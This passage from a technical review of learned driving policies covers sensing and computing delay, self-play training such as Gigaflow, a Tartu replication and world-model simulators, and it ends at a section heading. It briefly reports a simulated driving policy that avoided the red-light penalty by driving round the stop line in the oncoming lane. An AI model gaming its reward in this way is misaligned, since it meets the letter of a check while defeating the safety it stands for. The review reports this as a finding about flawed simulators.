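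The 150-millisecond threshold is therefore specific to one network at one set of speeds. It also depends on how Weng and Yun added the delay. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, they lengthened the interval between commands to match. With a 150-millisecond delay, each command took effect when its image was 150 milliseconds old and stayed in force for another 150, so the car acted on images up to 300 milliseconds old.

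Other experiments put the limit elsewhere:

- Liu and colleagues delayed the commands in single simulated encounters until the car crashed. Following a vehicle that braked suddenly 10 m ahead, the car could afford 411 milliseconds at 35 km/h and 622 at 20 km/h. When a pedestrian emerged from behind parked vehicles 3.9 m ahead, it could afford only 160 milliseconds at 25 km/h.
- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, tested a much larger network on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes scored from 0 to 100. It scored 80.3 at its normal latency of 110 milliseconds, 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at a full second, a much gentler decline. One likely reason is that the network outputs a path several steps long, so the car has something sensible to follow while it waits.
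- In *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), a research system called VAD drove faster than UniAD and was more sensitive to computing delay. Uneven latency from frame to frame also made driving worse.
- *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) added delays of up to 300 milliseconds to a simulated model car that moves at 0.15 m/s. The car covers 4.5 cm in that time, a distance that a car in city traffic covers in about 3 milliseconds.

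Weng and Yun's network runs faster on smaller images, but they contain less detail, which makes traffic lights hard to recognise. The car ran 42 red lights in 12 runs with small images and a 50-millisecond delay, compared with 14 with full-size images and a 100-millisecond delay. A version that switched to full-size images only near traffic lights ran 15 red lights and had no collisions, but it got the lights' locations from the simulator.

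### A fast loop around a slow one

Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways to control the car between network outputs. The car can hold its last command, as in Weng and Yun's experiment, or keep following its last planned path and correct its steering with fresh measurements of its own motion. With held commands, SimLingo, a leading model on Bench2Drive, collided on 80 to 90% of routes when the deadline was shorter than its computing time.

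*Beyond Planning* describes DIVA, whose perception and planning networks produce a route and a target speed. A much smaller network, the control decoder, turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands 20 times a second. A cycle takes 3.8 milliseconds when only the control decoder runs and about 18.6 milliseconds when the perception network also runs.

Between perception updates, DIVA uses the car's own movement to adjust its stored route. If the car has travelled 2 m and turned 3 degrees since the last camera image, DIVA shifts and rotates the route by the same amounts, which gives the route's current position relative to the car without a new image. The control decoder also receives the car's current speed and rate of turn, and a signal for how old the stored perception is.

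The inner loop relies on a model of the car. In training, the control decoder proposes commands for the next two seconds, and the model calculates the resulting motion in 0.05-second steps, accounting for brake lag and limits on how fast the wheels turn. Training then reduces the difference between that motion and an expert driver's. On the road, the same model predicts the car's speed and rate of turn one step ahead. If the measurements keep differing from the prediction, DIVA estimates the cause, such as steering that pulls to one side, and compensates. When the researchers added a steering bias on one route, this estimate converged within 0.25 seconds, while controllers without it left the lane and crashed.

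The test used 52 difficult Bench2Drive routes and delayed perception by 0.1 seconds. With the fast loop, DIVA's driving score hardly changed as perception slowed to 5 updates per second, and the car drifted only slightly further from the lane centre. When the same network held its commands between updates, the score collapsed at 5 updates per second. At that rate, the held commands are based on images 0.1 to 0.3 seconds old, roughly the range in which Weng and Yun's car began to fail. Such delays matter because a car that keeps turning at 0.3 radians per second for 0.2 seconds too long ends up pointing 3.4 degrees off course, which at 10 m/s carries it 0.6 m sideways every second until it corrects.

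A conventional controller that also ran 20 times a second, following the shifted route at the current speed, stayed close to its normal score too. The main benefit therefore came from fresh measurements of the car's own motion, and DIVA's learned model contributed more to smoothness and to coping with a faulty car. Neither controller predicts how other road users will move. Both keep the target speed from the last perception update, which works only while traffic changes little in a fifth of a second. Only four of the 52 routes tested emergency braking, where a delay of up to 0.2 seconds lets a car at 14 m/s travel up to 2.8 m further.

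*ROSE-Drive* (2026) divides the work the same way at larger scale. It skips the large driving model on about 71% of simulation steps, while feedback control keeps running on current observations.

### Forecasting the present

The same idea can work for other road users, though their motion is less certain than the car's own. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposed judging a detector by how well its output matches the world when the output appears. If a detector takes 200 milliseconds, it reports a van where the van was 200 milliseconds earlier. Detectors did much worse under this measure than in ordinary tests. Choosing which frames to process, tracking objects between frames and forecasting their positions recovered much of the loss. Each system also had a best compromise between speed and accuracy, because the added delay of a slower, more accurate detector offsets its gain in detail.

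The forecasts are accurate because they are short. With a 200-millisecond delay, the reported position of a van travelling at a steady 14 m/s is 2.8 m behind its true position. If the van began braking at 3 m/s² when the camera took the picture, a forecast that assumes constant velocity is wrong by only 6 cm. Over this interval, a very simple forecast corrects the position error nearly as well as a much faster computer would.

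SWIFT applies the principle to a world model that is far too slow to drive with directly. The world model runs on one graphics processor, takes 0.94 seconds to compute each update and starts a new one every second. By the time the driving network uses an update, the images behind it are between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old. SWIFT therefore trains the world model to predict the next two seconds, which covers this delay. During driving, the world model generates no video and passes on only its internal description of the scene. A second processor encodes the latest camera images in under 20 milliseconds and combines them with that description ten times a second.

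SWIFT drove well with a world model up to 1.9 seconds out of date, but its score fell to 11.3 when its commands were a second late. A system can use an old description of the scene if it has learned how such scenes develop. The car's current actions still have to depend on recent images, partly because old ones may show no sign of some events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry.

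So prediction can make up for slow sensing when the delay is a few tenths of a second and the thing predicted is already in view and moving steadily. It works best for the car's own motion. As the left turn showed, fast sensing can replace prediction only for choices that the car can still revise at the next cycle.

### Event cameras

To respond to unpredictable events, the car needs sensors that report sooner. An ordinary camera delivers complete images at fixed intervals, while each pixel in an event camera independently sends a signal whenever its brightness changes by more than a set proportion. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) lists the advantages of event cameras as timing accurate to microseconds, almost no motion blur, and good vision in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas.

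An event camera's weakness is that it produces few signals when little in its view changes. When a car follows a van at a constant distance, the van's image barely moves and produces few signals, although the camera would detect the van's brake lights as soon as they came on. *Event Camera Meets Mobile Embodied Perception* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends combining event cameras with ordinary ones, which record colour and texture even in a still scene.

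Daniel Gehrig and Davide Scaramuzza combined an ordinary camera with an event camera in *Low-Latency Automotive Vision with Event Cameras* (*Nature*, 2024). Their detector uses images from the ordinary camera at 20 frames per second and updates its detections from the event camera in between. They reported that the pair of cameras matched the latency of a camera running at 5,000 frames per second while producing about as much data as one running at 45.

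Sensing between frames shortens stopping distance only modestly. At 20 frames per second, the wait for the next image is at most 50 milliseconds, in which a car travels 0.7 m at 14 m/s and 1.5 m at 30 m/s. That 1.5 m is about 2% of the 67 m the car needs to stop from 30 m/s. Confirming objects sooner could save more distance. Software that waits for five frames before it treats an object as real takes 0.2 seconds from the first frame to the last, and signals arriving between frames might shorten that.

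An event camera also does not reduce computing time, so a short forecast helps even with such a fast sensor. According to *Bend the Clock* (Sen, Cottereau and colleagues, 2026), modern detectors for event cameras still need tens of milliseconds, and their accuracy drops substantially when measured against the scene at the moment their output is ready. The paper's system, ChronoFuse, predicts where objects will be at that moment. On recordings from a car, it recovered 71% of the lost accuracy and added less than a millisecond of computing. On recordings of fast-moving drones, it recovered 91%.

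### A second frame and the copycat shortcut

A current image also doesn't help if the policy has learned to ignore it. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes this problem. The paper is the research group KE:SAI's recipe for a driving policy that it trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. The policy receives the front-camera image, an image from one second earlier and the car's speed.

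The older image lets the model see motion, which a single frame can't show. KE:SAI lists the second frame among the four elements that mattered most in its experiments. The long gap between frames also makes speed easier to judge. With a position error of 10 cm per frame, two frames a second apart give a velocity error of 0.14 m/s, a tenth of the error from frames 0.1 seconds apart. But the result is an average over that second, so it lags behind changes in speed. A van that began braking at 3 m/s² half a second ago has lost 1.5 m/s, but its average speed over the last second has fallen by only 0.4 m/s.

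Training a policy with information about the past can also cause what researchers call the *copycat problem*. Human drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing, so a policy that is given the car's current speed can match most of the recorded driving by continuing at that speed. On the road, it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) explains why the error is hard to detect in recordings. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action brakes a fraction of a second after the human does in the recordings, and it is right almost all the time because the driver rarely changes what she is doing. On the road there is no human to copy, so the policy repeats its own last action and never begins to brake. If the car is standing still, it may never move off. The paper's remedy is to give the rare moments of change more weight in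 training.

KE:SAI instead withholds the car's speed in the first of three training stages, while the network learns to recognise what is in the images. The second stage adds the speed and teaches the network to drive. The third adds target points along the route, which are another shortcut because a policy can steer towards a point even when it lies off the road. In that stage KE:SAI removes each of the three points 91% of the time, so about 75% of the examples contain none and the policy still has to drive from the images.

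DIVA had the same problem with a different input. When its control decoder received the car's acceleration, it could work out its own previous command and copy it. After each gear change, when the engine briefly stops pulling, the car would settle into gentle acceleration because that was what it measured. This version matched the normal one in a test on recorded data, but in closed-loop driving it completed 82% of the average route instead of 92%. Its driving score was nine points lower, though with 52 routes a difference of that size could just about be chance. A copycat policy in effect makes a constant-velocity forecast of its own motion, and a faster camera would not help it because it ignores the images.

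## Driving policies trained in simulation with no forecasting module

Self-play avoids the copycat problem, because it has no recorded driver to copy and a policy that keeps doing what it was doing soon crashes. The best-known driving policy trained this way comes from Gigaflow, a simulator and training system built at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes this policy, which has no forecasting module, does not search through possible futures and never saw a human drive during training. It still drives well, which is evidence that a car doesn't need explicit forecasts to do so.

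### How self-play works

Each simulated world is a road map with up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and one network controls them all. Training repeats four steps:

1. The simulator puts the road users at random positions on the road and gives each one a size, a destination and a driving style.
2. Every 0.3 simulated seconds, each road user receives a list of numbers describing its surroundings, and the network picks one of 12 actions. An action combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.
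3. The simulator moves everyone according to a simple formula for vehicle motion, adds some random error and gives out rewards.
4. A value function, which the system trains with the Bellman equation, judges each action. The algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and the others less likely.

The list of numbers covers the road user's own motion, nearby lanes and road edges, traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 of the nearest other road users. It leaves out their accelerations, destinations and driving styles. The network has no memory, so it can't work out an acceleration by comparing speeds at two moments. When the van ahead is doing 10 m/s, the policy's input is the same whether the van is cruising or in the middle of an emergency stop. The policy therefore has to keep a gap that is safe either way, and it learns from experience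 how large that gap must be.

The reward consists of simple terms. The table lists the main ones.

| Event | Reward | Range of the random setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | counts within 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 · speed in m/s) | α from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | α from 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −α | α from 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration, cornering or jerk, per step | −α for each limit exceeded | α from 0 to 0.1 |

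The simulator draws each road user's weights α at random and includes them in that road user's input, so one network can produce many driving styles. Road users with a small weight on red lights will run them to save time, and a rare few drive against the traffic. The input doesn't include anyone else's weights, so the policy has to cope with both careful and reckless drivers without information about which are which. Up to 5% of road users also occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason, so unexpected braking is routine in training.

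Gigaflow's training uses a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, which gives a horizon of five minutes. A crash 20 seconds ahead keeps about 94% of its weight. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed simulates only the next four seconds. So although Gigaflow's policy makes no forecast while driving, its training accounts for much later consequences.

Because most driving is uneventful, the system discards about 80% of its experience and learns from the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than the value function had estimated. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At Apple's estimate of under $5 per million km, a run costs less than $8,000. The policy and the value function each have about 3 million weights, and the car needs only the policy to drive.

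Driving skills appear in stages as training continues. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 1 billion, they avoided collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes, and after 100 billion, they all merged reliably.

### Results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without retraining it. In CARLA, the car drives routes of 1 to 3 km with scripted hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Waymax replays eight-second scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. Here, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths at speeds set by a version of the IDM formula. The third benchmark was the reactive version of nuPlan.

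| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best competitor tested |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 (hand-written driver) |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 (hand-written driver) |
| nuPlan, Val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 (imitation policy) |

The hand-written driver in CARLA also received the exact positions of all traffic. Apple devised the Waymax score, which multiplies progress by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road. On nuPlan, Apple's policy leads by less than two points, and PDM-Closed scores 92 with a forecast that assumes constant velocity. The IDM vehicles in nuPlan and Waymax are also easy to predict, so a good forecaster has little advantage there.

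The team watched every collision. In nuPlan there were 15 in 1,118 scenes. In nine, the benchmark or sensor noise had placed a road user inside the car's outline. In four, pedestrians followed their recorded paths into the car while it was standing still or swerving, and in the last two, other vehicles ran red lights. In Waymax there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The simulated vehicles caused about 104, sometimes by swerving straight into the car, and 78 scenes began with a collision already under way. The remaining five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

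This is a strong result, but the policy's developers decided who was at fault, and a driver with more foresight might have avoided some of the 104 badly behaved vehicles. Five avoidable collisions in 98 hours is about one every 20 hours, which would be alarming on a real road, though the rate doesn't carry over directly because the scenes contain more interaction than ordinary driving.

The paper's most quoted figure is an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. In that test, copies of the policy controlled all the traffic, every copy had a cautious style, and the maps came from the simulator in which the policy had trained. The figure therefore measures how well a cautious policy drives among copies of itself. The policy also chose its actions 15 times a second instead of about three, but the test removed the random errors in vehicle motion at the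 same time, so the gain from reacting faster is unknown.

### What the policy knows about the future

To see what the value function had learned, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a simulated driver at every point on a stretch of road and plotted the value estimated at each one. Values were low where the driver was taking a corner too fast. Near a car moving at 36 km/h, a stationary driver got low values just in front of the car, while a driver moving at 72 km/h got them behind it, where the driver would run into the car.

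The policy's behaviour also depended on distant events. When the road was clear, it drove straight to its goal in 20 seconds. When the researchers blocked the route 156 m ahead, it took another route. In other tests, a scripted car nearby either kept its speed or did something unexpected. The policy overtook a car that stopped in front of it, and it turned left when an oncoming car gave way. It made a three-point turn if an oncoming car stopped, and drove round the block if the car kept its speed.

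It seems fair to call this prediction learned in advance. A low value in front of a moving car reflects what usually happens over the next few seconds, although, as in the overtaking example, it doesn't show where anyone will be. The evidence about the policy is weaker, because the policy shares no weights with the value network and only the policy drives. Going round an obstruction 156 m away requires knowledge of the road layout, but no estimate of what another driver will do, because the road stays blocked. The tests with scripted cars come closer to requiring such an estimate, but even there the policy may only have learned which action works best when an oncoming car has slowed down.

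The program did make a very short forecast at each step, because nuPlan requires a planned path. It simulated the whole scene for 0.3 seconds, with copies of the policy controlling every road user, and submitted the car's resulting path. Even a constant-velocity forecast is off by only centimetres over that time, so this step can't have added much foresight.

### The Tartu replication

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to reproduce the approach for a car they hope to run in their city. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two networks on a detailed map with 436 km of Tartu's lanes. Each network had about 600,000 weights, a tenth of Gigaflow's total, and trained for 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. One was a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and received only the current state.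 The other also had a memory. The table shows their results on CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 routes, with infractions per kilometre.

| | Transformer, current state only | Network with memory | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated experience | 57 years | 630 years | 9,500 years |
| Driving score | 29 | 30 | 93 |
| Route completed | 84% | 56% | 97% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
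| Red-light violations | 2.20 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The Transformer scored very poorly, but it hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Over three CARLA benchmarks, with three runs of each route, it collided with vehicles 15 times and with a pedestrian once. The network with memory crashed more often, although it had eleven times as much experience. Avoiding collisions in CARLA evidently doesn't require memory, though memory could still be useful, since the two networks differed in other ways too.

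Most of the lost points had other causes. Sisask and colleagues found that the car left its route in 45% of scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In another 17% it got stuck, for example when it pulled out to pass and met an oncoming car, and both stopped and waited. The car was not rewarded in training for stopping at stop signs. Of 117 violations the team reviewed, 62% happened at junctions where nobody was in the way, and 14% were dangerous.

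Most of the red-light violations came from a mismatch between the rules of the two simulators. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by driving round the simulated stop line in the oncoming lane, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Better forecasts of other road users would have prevented very few of these failures.

The Waymax results are weaker. The Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes, five times Gigaflow's rate. In 14% of the failures the team examined, the car hit a vehicle that braked ahead of it or while coming from the side. More foresight or a larger gap would have helped in those cases.

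The policy's handling of pedestrians shows foresight learned in training. When a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the car stopped in 14% of cases, passed in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. Passing behind someone works only if they keep walking. The simulated pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never turned back, so the policy probably learned something close to a constant-velocity forecast, which would fail with a child who runs back for a ball.

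### From object lists to camera images

All these policies received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, in some cases even for road users that no camera could have seen. A real car has to get this information from its sensors.

One solution is to train a policy on object lists and then use it to teach a second policy that sees images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gigapixel, a simulator that draws the world as simple boxes and strips. The second policy drives all the cars. Whenever it reaches a new situation, the program copies the scene, the first policy drives on from there in the copy, and the second policy learns to output the path that the first one took. The researchers then adapted the second policy's image-processing part to real photographs and left its planning part unchanged.

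The HUGSIM simulator reconstructs real streets in photorealistic detail and lets the car drive through them. There, the self-play version of one network scored 33.2 out of 100, compared with 20.7 for the same network trained to imitate people. When a vehicle ahead slowed to a stop in one scene, the imitation policy kept going and hit it, while the self-play policy slowed down and steered round it. With a more elaborate planner that chooses among 64 paths, self-play led by less, 38.5 to 35.7.

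Applied Intuition, a company that makes driving software, used a more varied simulator than Gigaflow. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) criticise Gigaflow for training on variants of a few synthetic maps and leaving out things a real driver meets, such as roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. TerraZero fills real road maps with rule-based traffic that includes these hazards, and varies the scene in every episode. In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a policy trained there by self-play alone scored 94.19 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, against 92.28 for the best imitation planner, and 70.87 against 63.66 on InterPlan, a harder set of altered scenes. The policy had trained on maps of the same cities, but not on any recorded driving.

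In *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the company adapted this policy to camera images. It froze the part of the network that picks actions and trained a new front end to turn images into the same internal description that the object lists had produced. This training used about 51 hours of recorded images, each paired with a list of the objects in it, and did not use human driving as a target. In the later version, the camera policy scored 0.548 on HUGSIM, or 97.5% of what the original policy scored with object lists. Three systems trained by imitation scored between 0.187 and 0.266. The comparison somewhat favors the camera policy, because its training also included 300,000 images rendered from the test scenes.

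HUGSIM's hardest scenes are a poor test of how well a policy reacts to traffic. In some of them, other vehicles hit the car whatever it does, and a policy that accelerated straight ahead and ignored traffic scored higher there than every policy that reacted.

For benchmarks that score a planned path, Xiong and colleagues used a forecast only in training. A second teacher, which had learned from the self-play policy's driving, proposed 16 paths for each scene. They kept the path that worked best if everyone else held their speed and heading, and trained the camera network to output that path directly. The camera network scored 95.5 on NAVSIM's standard test, more than any earlier system that drives from sensor data. On a harder test that also starts the car from disturbed positions, the teacher's score rose from 62.1 to 65.6 when the IDM formula replaced the constant-velocity forecast. The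 replacement made no difference on the standard test.

### Caution about hidden vehicles

Both projects have a policy that sees only images learn from one that sees everything. If the policy that sees everything brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a wall, the image policy has to learn to brake for no visible reason. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026), from the car-parts maker Valeo, avoids this by running self-play directly on images. Each road user gets a simple drawing of the scene from each of its four cameras, at only 96 by 54 pixels. The resulting policy, Alberti, trained on 35 million km of driving.

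In the simulator where it trained, Alberti crashed somewhat more often than a matched policy that was given full object lists. It also ran many more red lights, possibly because a distant light covers only a few pixels. On road layouts from Waymo's recordings, Alberti reached 86% of its goals, compared with 72% for the object-list policy, and collided less than half as often.

The most interesting test used blind corners with an oncoming car out of sight. Alberti approached more slowly than the object-list policy, so it was further from the hidden car when the car appeared. At similar corners with no hidden car, Alberti was just as careful, while the object-list policy accelerated because its object list showed no car there. Wang, Jia and colleagues had argued that a learned policy can't connect hidden road users with safe actions. Alberti learned to do so from crashes in simulation, without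 a module that estimates who might be round the corner.

Yin and colleagues also trained an object-list policy that received neither the speeds of other road users nor two measurements of its own position in the lane. Without speeds or memory, a policy can't make even a constant-velocity forecast. In self-play at medium traffic density, its at-fault collision rate was 0.037, slightly lower than the full-information policy's 0.043, but it reached fewer goals. On the Waymo layouts, its collision rate was about twice as high. A policy can apparently make up for missing information by driving more cautiously, but that caution may not suit roads it hasn't trained on.

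### Conventions that people do not share

Self-play trains a policy to coordinate with copies of itself, and several sets of driving habits would work equally well among copies. Driving on the left, for example, is safe only if every other driver does it too.

The Tartu team found a mild version of this. They sent two copies of the policy towards a junction on a collision course, one on the main road and one on a side road where it should have given way. The copies never collided in 63 trials, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one trial. The copies had learned to avoid each other without using the rule that human drivers would expect them to follow.

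Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much such habits matter among people. They trained a policy by self-play with only a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road, then tested it among recorded human traffic, which doesn't react to the policy's driving. The policy caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. It also squeezed through narrow gaps and drove as fast as it could, finishing its trips in about 3.8 seconds on average.

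Their remedy is to train a small imitation policy τ on a little human driving and to penalise the self-play policy π for differing from it:

loss = self-play loss + λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty for differing from the human example. The penalty applies in the situations the self-play policy gets into, so it pulls the policy towards human habits while the policy practises against copies of itself.

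Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play training reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, and three hours reduced it to 0.6%. The average trip took 6.4 seconds. The share of at-fault collisions that happened at more than 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. SMART, a network trained by imitation on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. SPACeR, an earlier method, also ties self-play to human driving, but its imitation model learned from 500,000 recorded scenes.

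The simulated scenes also take their maps, starting positions and goals from Waymo's recordings, so the 30 minutes are not quite all the human data involved. The starting policy was also unusually crude, and human data would probably add less to Gigaflow, whose longer list of rewards already discourages many odd habits. In the 200 hardest scenes, even the improved policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. Still, a small sample of human driving removed most of the bare policy's collisions, which suggests that the policy already had the necessary skill and mainly lacked knowledge of how people drive.

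### The simulator as a world model

One could object that self-play still relies on a world model, only in training instead of on the car. A simulator is itself a model of traffic, and Gigaflow's training called its simulator a trillion times.

The objection is right about training, which depended on a simulator. This work doesn't support the stronger claim that a car can learn to drive from recorded driving and real roads without one. But the simulator contains much less than a full world model would. Programmers supplied the road maps, the traffic lights, a formula for how vehicles move and the rewards, but not how drivers merge, yield or cut in. The policy learned that in training and stores it in its weights, and it is the knowledge a forecasting module would need most. These tests therefore support the weaker claim well, that the car needs no explicit model on board.

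A simulator's errors and omissions also affect the policy trained in it. In Tartu, a policy used the loophole at the stop line to run red lights, and the same team's policies made hardly any progress in CARLA until the training cars varied in how strongly they responded to steering and acceleration. Gigaflow's designers limited red lights to 10 seconds because a policy that discounts later rewards may learn to run a long one. The policy still waits at longer lights, presumably because it has no memory and so can't track how long it has waited.

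### Tests on real roads

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation. They wrote that others would need methods for transferring such policies to real vehicles before anyone could make claims about the physical world. The later work comes closest to real driving with HUGSIM's reconstructed streets and NAVSIM's real images. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question whether their test results will carry over to the road, and Yin and colleagues have not yet closed the gap between their drawings and real camera images.

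The Tartu team has the most concrete plan for a road test, since it trained its policy on simulated versions of the streets where the car would drive. In 2026 the team judged that the policy still crashed and left the road too often. The policy also assumes perfect knowledge of its surroundings, so the team wants to train it with hidden objects and detection errors before it drives in traffic.

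## Learned world models as training simulators and as planners

In Gigaflow and its successors, programmers supplied the roads and the rules of motion, and the policies still had to learn to interpret real camera images. A learned world model is instead trained on recorded driving, and it can predict what the car will see as either video or a compressed description of the scene. Developers use these models as simulators and on-board planners, and also train with them to improve how a policy's network interprets a scene.

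### Why copied driving drifts

Practice matters most for policies that learn by imitation, because their errors compound. If a policy steers the car half a degree off course at 14 m/s, after three seconds the car is 0.37 m from where a human driver would have been, a position the recordings rarely show.

Imitation errors add up quickly when the policy can't recover from them. If a policy acts ten times a second, makes an error in one step out of a thousand and never recovers, it spends on average about 150 of the 600 steps in a one-minute drive off course. If it recovered from each error in one second, it would spend about 6 steps off course. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total penalty from imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

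As a remedy, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed in 2011 to let the policy drive while an expert records what she would have done at each moment, and then to train the policy on her answers. A half-trained policy would drift towards parked cars, which is dangerous on a public road but safe in a simulator. However, the simulator has to supply the camera image and the right action for every position the policy reaches, and a recording contains them only for the positions the human driver occupied.

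### Two simulators made from recordings

The company comma.ai develops openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for production cars. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai built two simulators from recorded driving and trained a policy in each.

One simulator uses *reprojection*, which redraws a recorded image as a camera slightly to one side would have seen it. It does this with a depth map, which gives the distance to everything in the image. The method assumes that nothing else in the scene changes, but a neighbouring driver may react if the car swerves towards her. It also has to invent whatever was hidden from the original camera, and it gets reflections wrong at night.

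To keep these faults small, comma.ai usually limits the simulated car to within 4 m of the recorded one. If the simulated car brakes at 3 m/s² while the recorded car keeps its speed, they are 4 m apart after 1.6 seconds, so the simulated car can't practise a full stop.

Because the faults in the picture grow with distance from the recorded position, the policy can also learn to infer its displacement from them instead of from the lane. Goff and colleagues countered this by adding noise to the output of the part of the network that processes images, which limits that output to about 700 bits per image.

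The other simulator is a world model with 500 million parameters, trained on 400,000 one-minute clips, or about 6,700 hours of driving. A simulated drive works as follows:

1. The world model receives two seconds of past images and positions.
2. The policy chooses a steering curvature and an acceleration. A separate model of the car turns these into the next position, with variations in effects such as steering delay and wind.
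3. The world model generates the image that the camera would record from that position. It does this five times per simulated second.
4. The world model also outputs a path that leads from the current position back to where the human driver ended up. Training moves the policy's choice towards that path.

The fourth step works because the world model receives an extra second of the recording from later in the same drive, which Goff and colleagues call *future anchoring*. Without it, the world model, like any other imitator, doesn't steer back after an error. Future anchoring lets the model serve as Ross and Bagnell's expert because it has already been given the outcome. A car on the road couldn't use such a model, since the later images don't exist yet.

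Goff and colleagues tested the policies in MetaDrive, a separate simulator, and on recordings that they had held back from training.

| Test | Imitation from recordings only | Practice with reprojection | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error on recorded driving | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

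The policy that best matched the recordings drove worst, as in the open-loop comparisons on nuPlan. Practice in simulation improved the driving. For steering within and between lanes, a geometric simulator that assumes a static scene worked as well as a learned world model, so any advantage of the learned model would have to come from manoeuvres that these tests didn't include.

Over about two months of real driving, 500 openpilot users made some 47,000 trips with the policy trained in the reprojection simulator and 40,000 with the one trained in the world model. They had the system switched on for 48% of the distance with the first policy and 52% with the second. The company has since put the work into openpilot 0.10, according to its blog post on *Learning to Drive from a World Model*.

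These figures measure how much drivers used the system, and drivers choose when to switch it on, so the figures are weak evidence about safety. The policies also only steered, while a conventional cruise control set the speed using radar and the detected position of the car ahead. Even so, the policies ran in ordinary cars without the simulator, which is direct evidence that a car can use what a policy learned from a world model without running the model itself.

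### Practising rare events

*World Engine* (2026) applies the same idea to dangerous situations, but trains the policy with reinforcement learning instead of giving it a path to copy. The researchers first trained a policy by imitation and ran it on recorded scenes to find those in which its plan hit something or left the road. They rebuilt these scenes in 3D from the recorded images, so that a program could draw them from new viewpoints. A second learned model controlled the other vehicles, which responded to what the car did. This model can produce hundreds of variations of one scene, including sudden cut-ins. The policy then practised in these scenes for a reward, with a KL penalty for straying too far from its original driving.

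The researchers compared several kinds of extra training on rare, dangerous scenes from nuPlan, in closed loop. All the figures are out of 100.

| Extra training after imitation | Success rate | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 69.6 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
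| Driving in rare scenes, without the learned traffic model | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Driving in rare scenes, with the learned traffic model | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Adding more recordings, even of rare scenes, barely helped. Driving in the rebuilt scenes raised the overall score by about six points, and the learned traffic model added almost three more. The traffic model raised the success rate by 11 points but lowered progress by 9 points, so part of what the policy learned from more varied traffic was probably to drive more cautiously.

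The researchers repeated the training on Huawei's Advanced Driving System, which runs in more than a million cars. The starting policy had already learned from over 80,000 hours of driving. In simulated tests on the production hardware, the extra training reduced collisions by 45.5% in rare cut-in scenes, by 15.8% with pedestrians and cyclists, and by 13.2% with moving road users in common scenes.

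A road test of about 200 km in Shanghai adds little evidence. The original policy needed one safety intervention and the new one needed none. Even if both policies averaged one intervention per 200 km, the new one would complete the test without any 37% of the time.

*World Engine* can rebuild only the kinds of failure that the fleet has already recorded. Its images also get worse as the simulated car leaves the recorded path, much as reprojected images do.

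### What Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA generate

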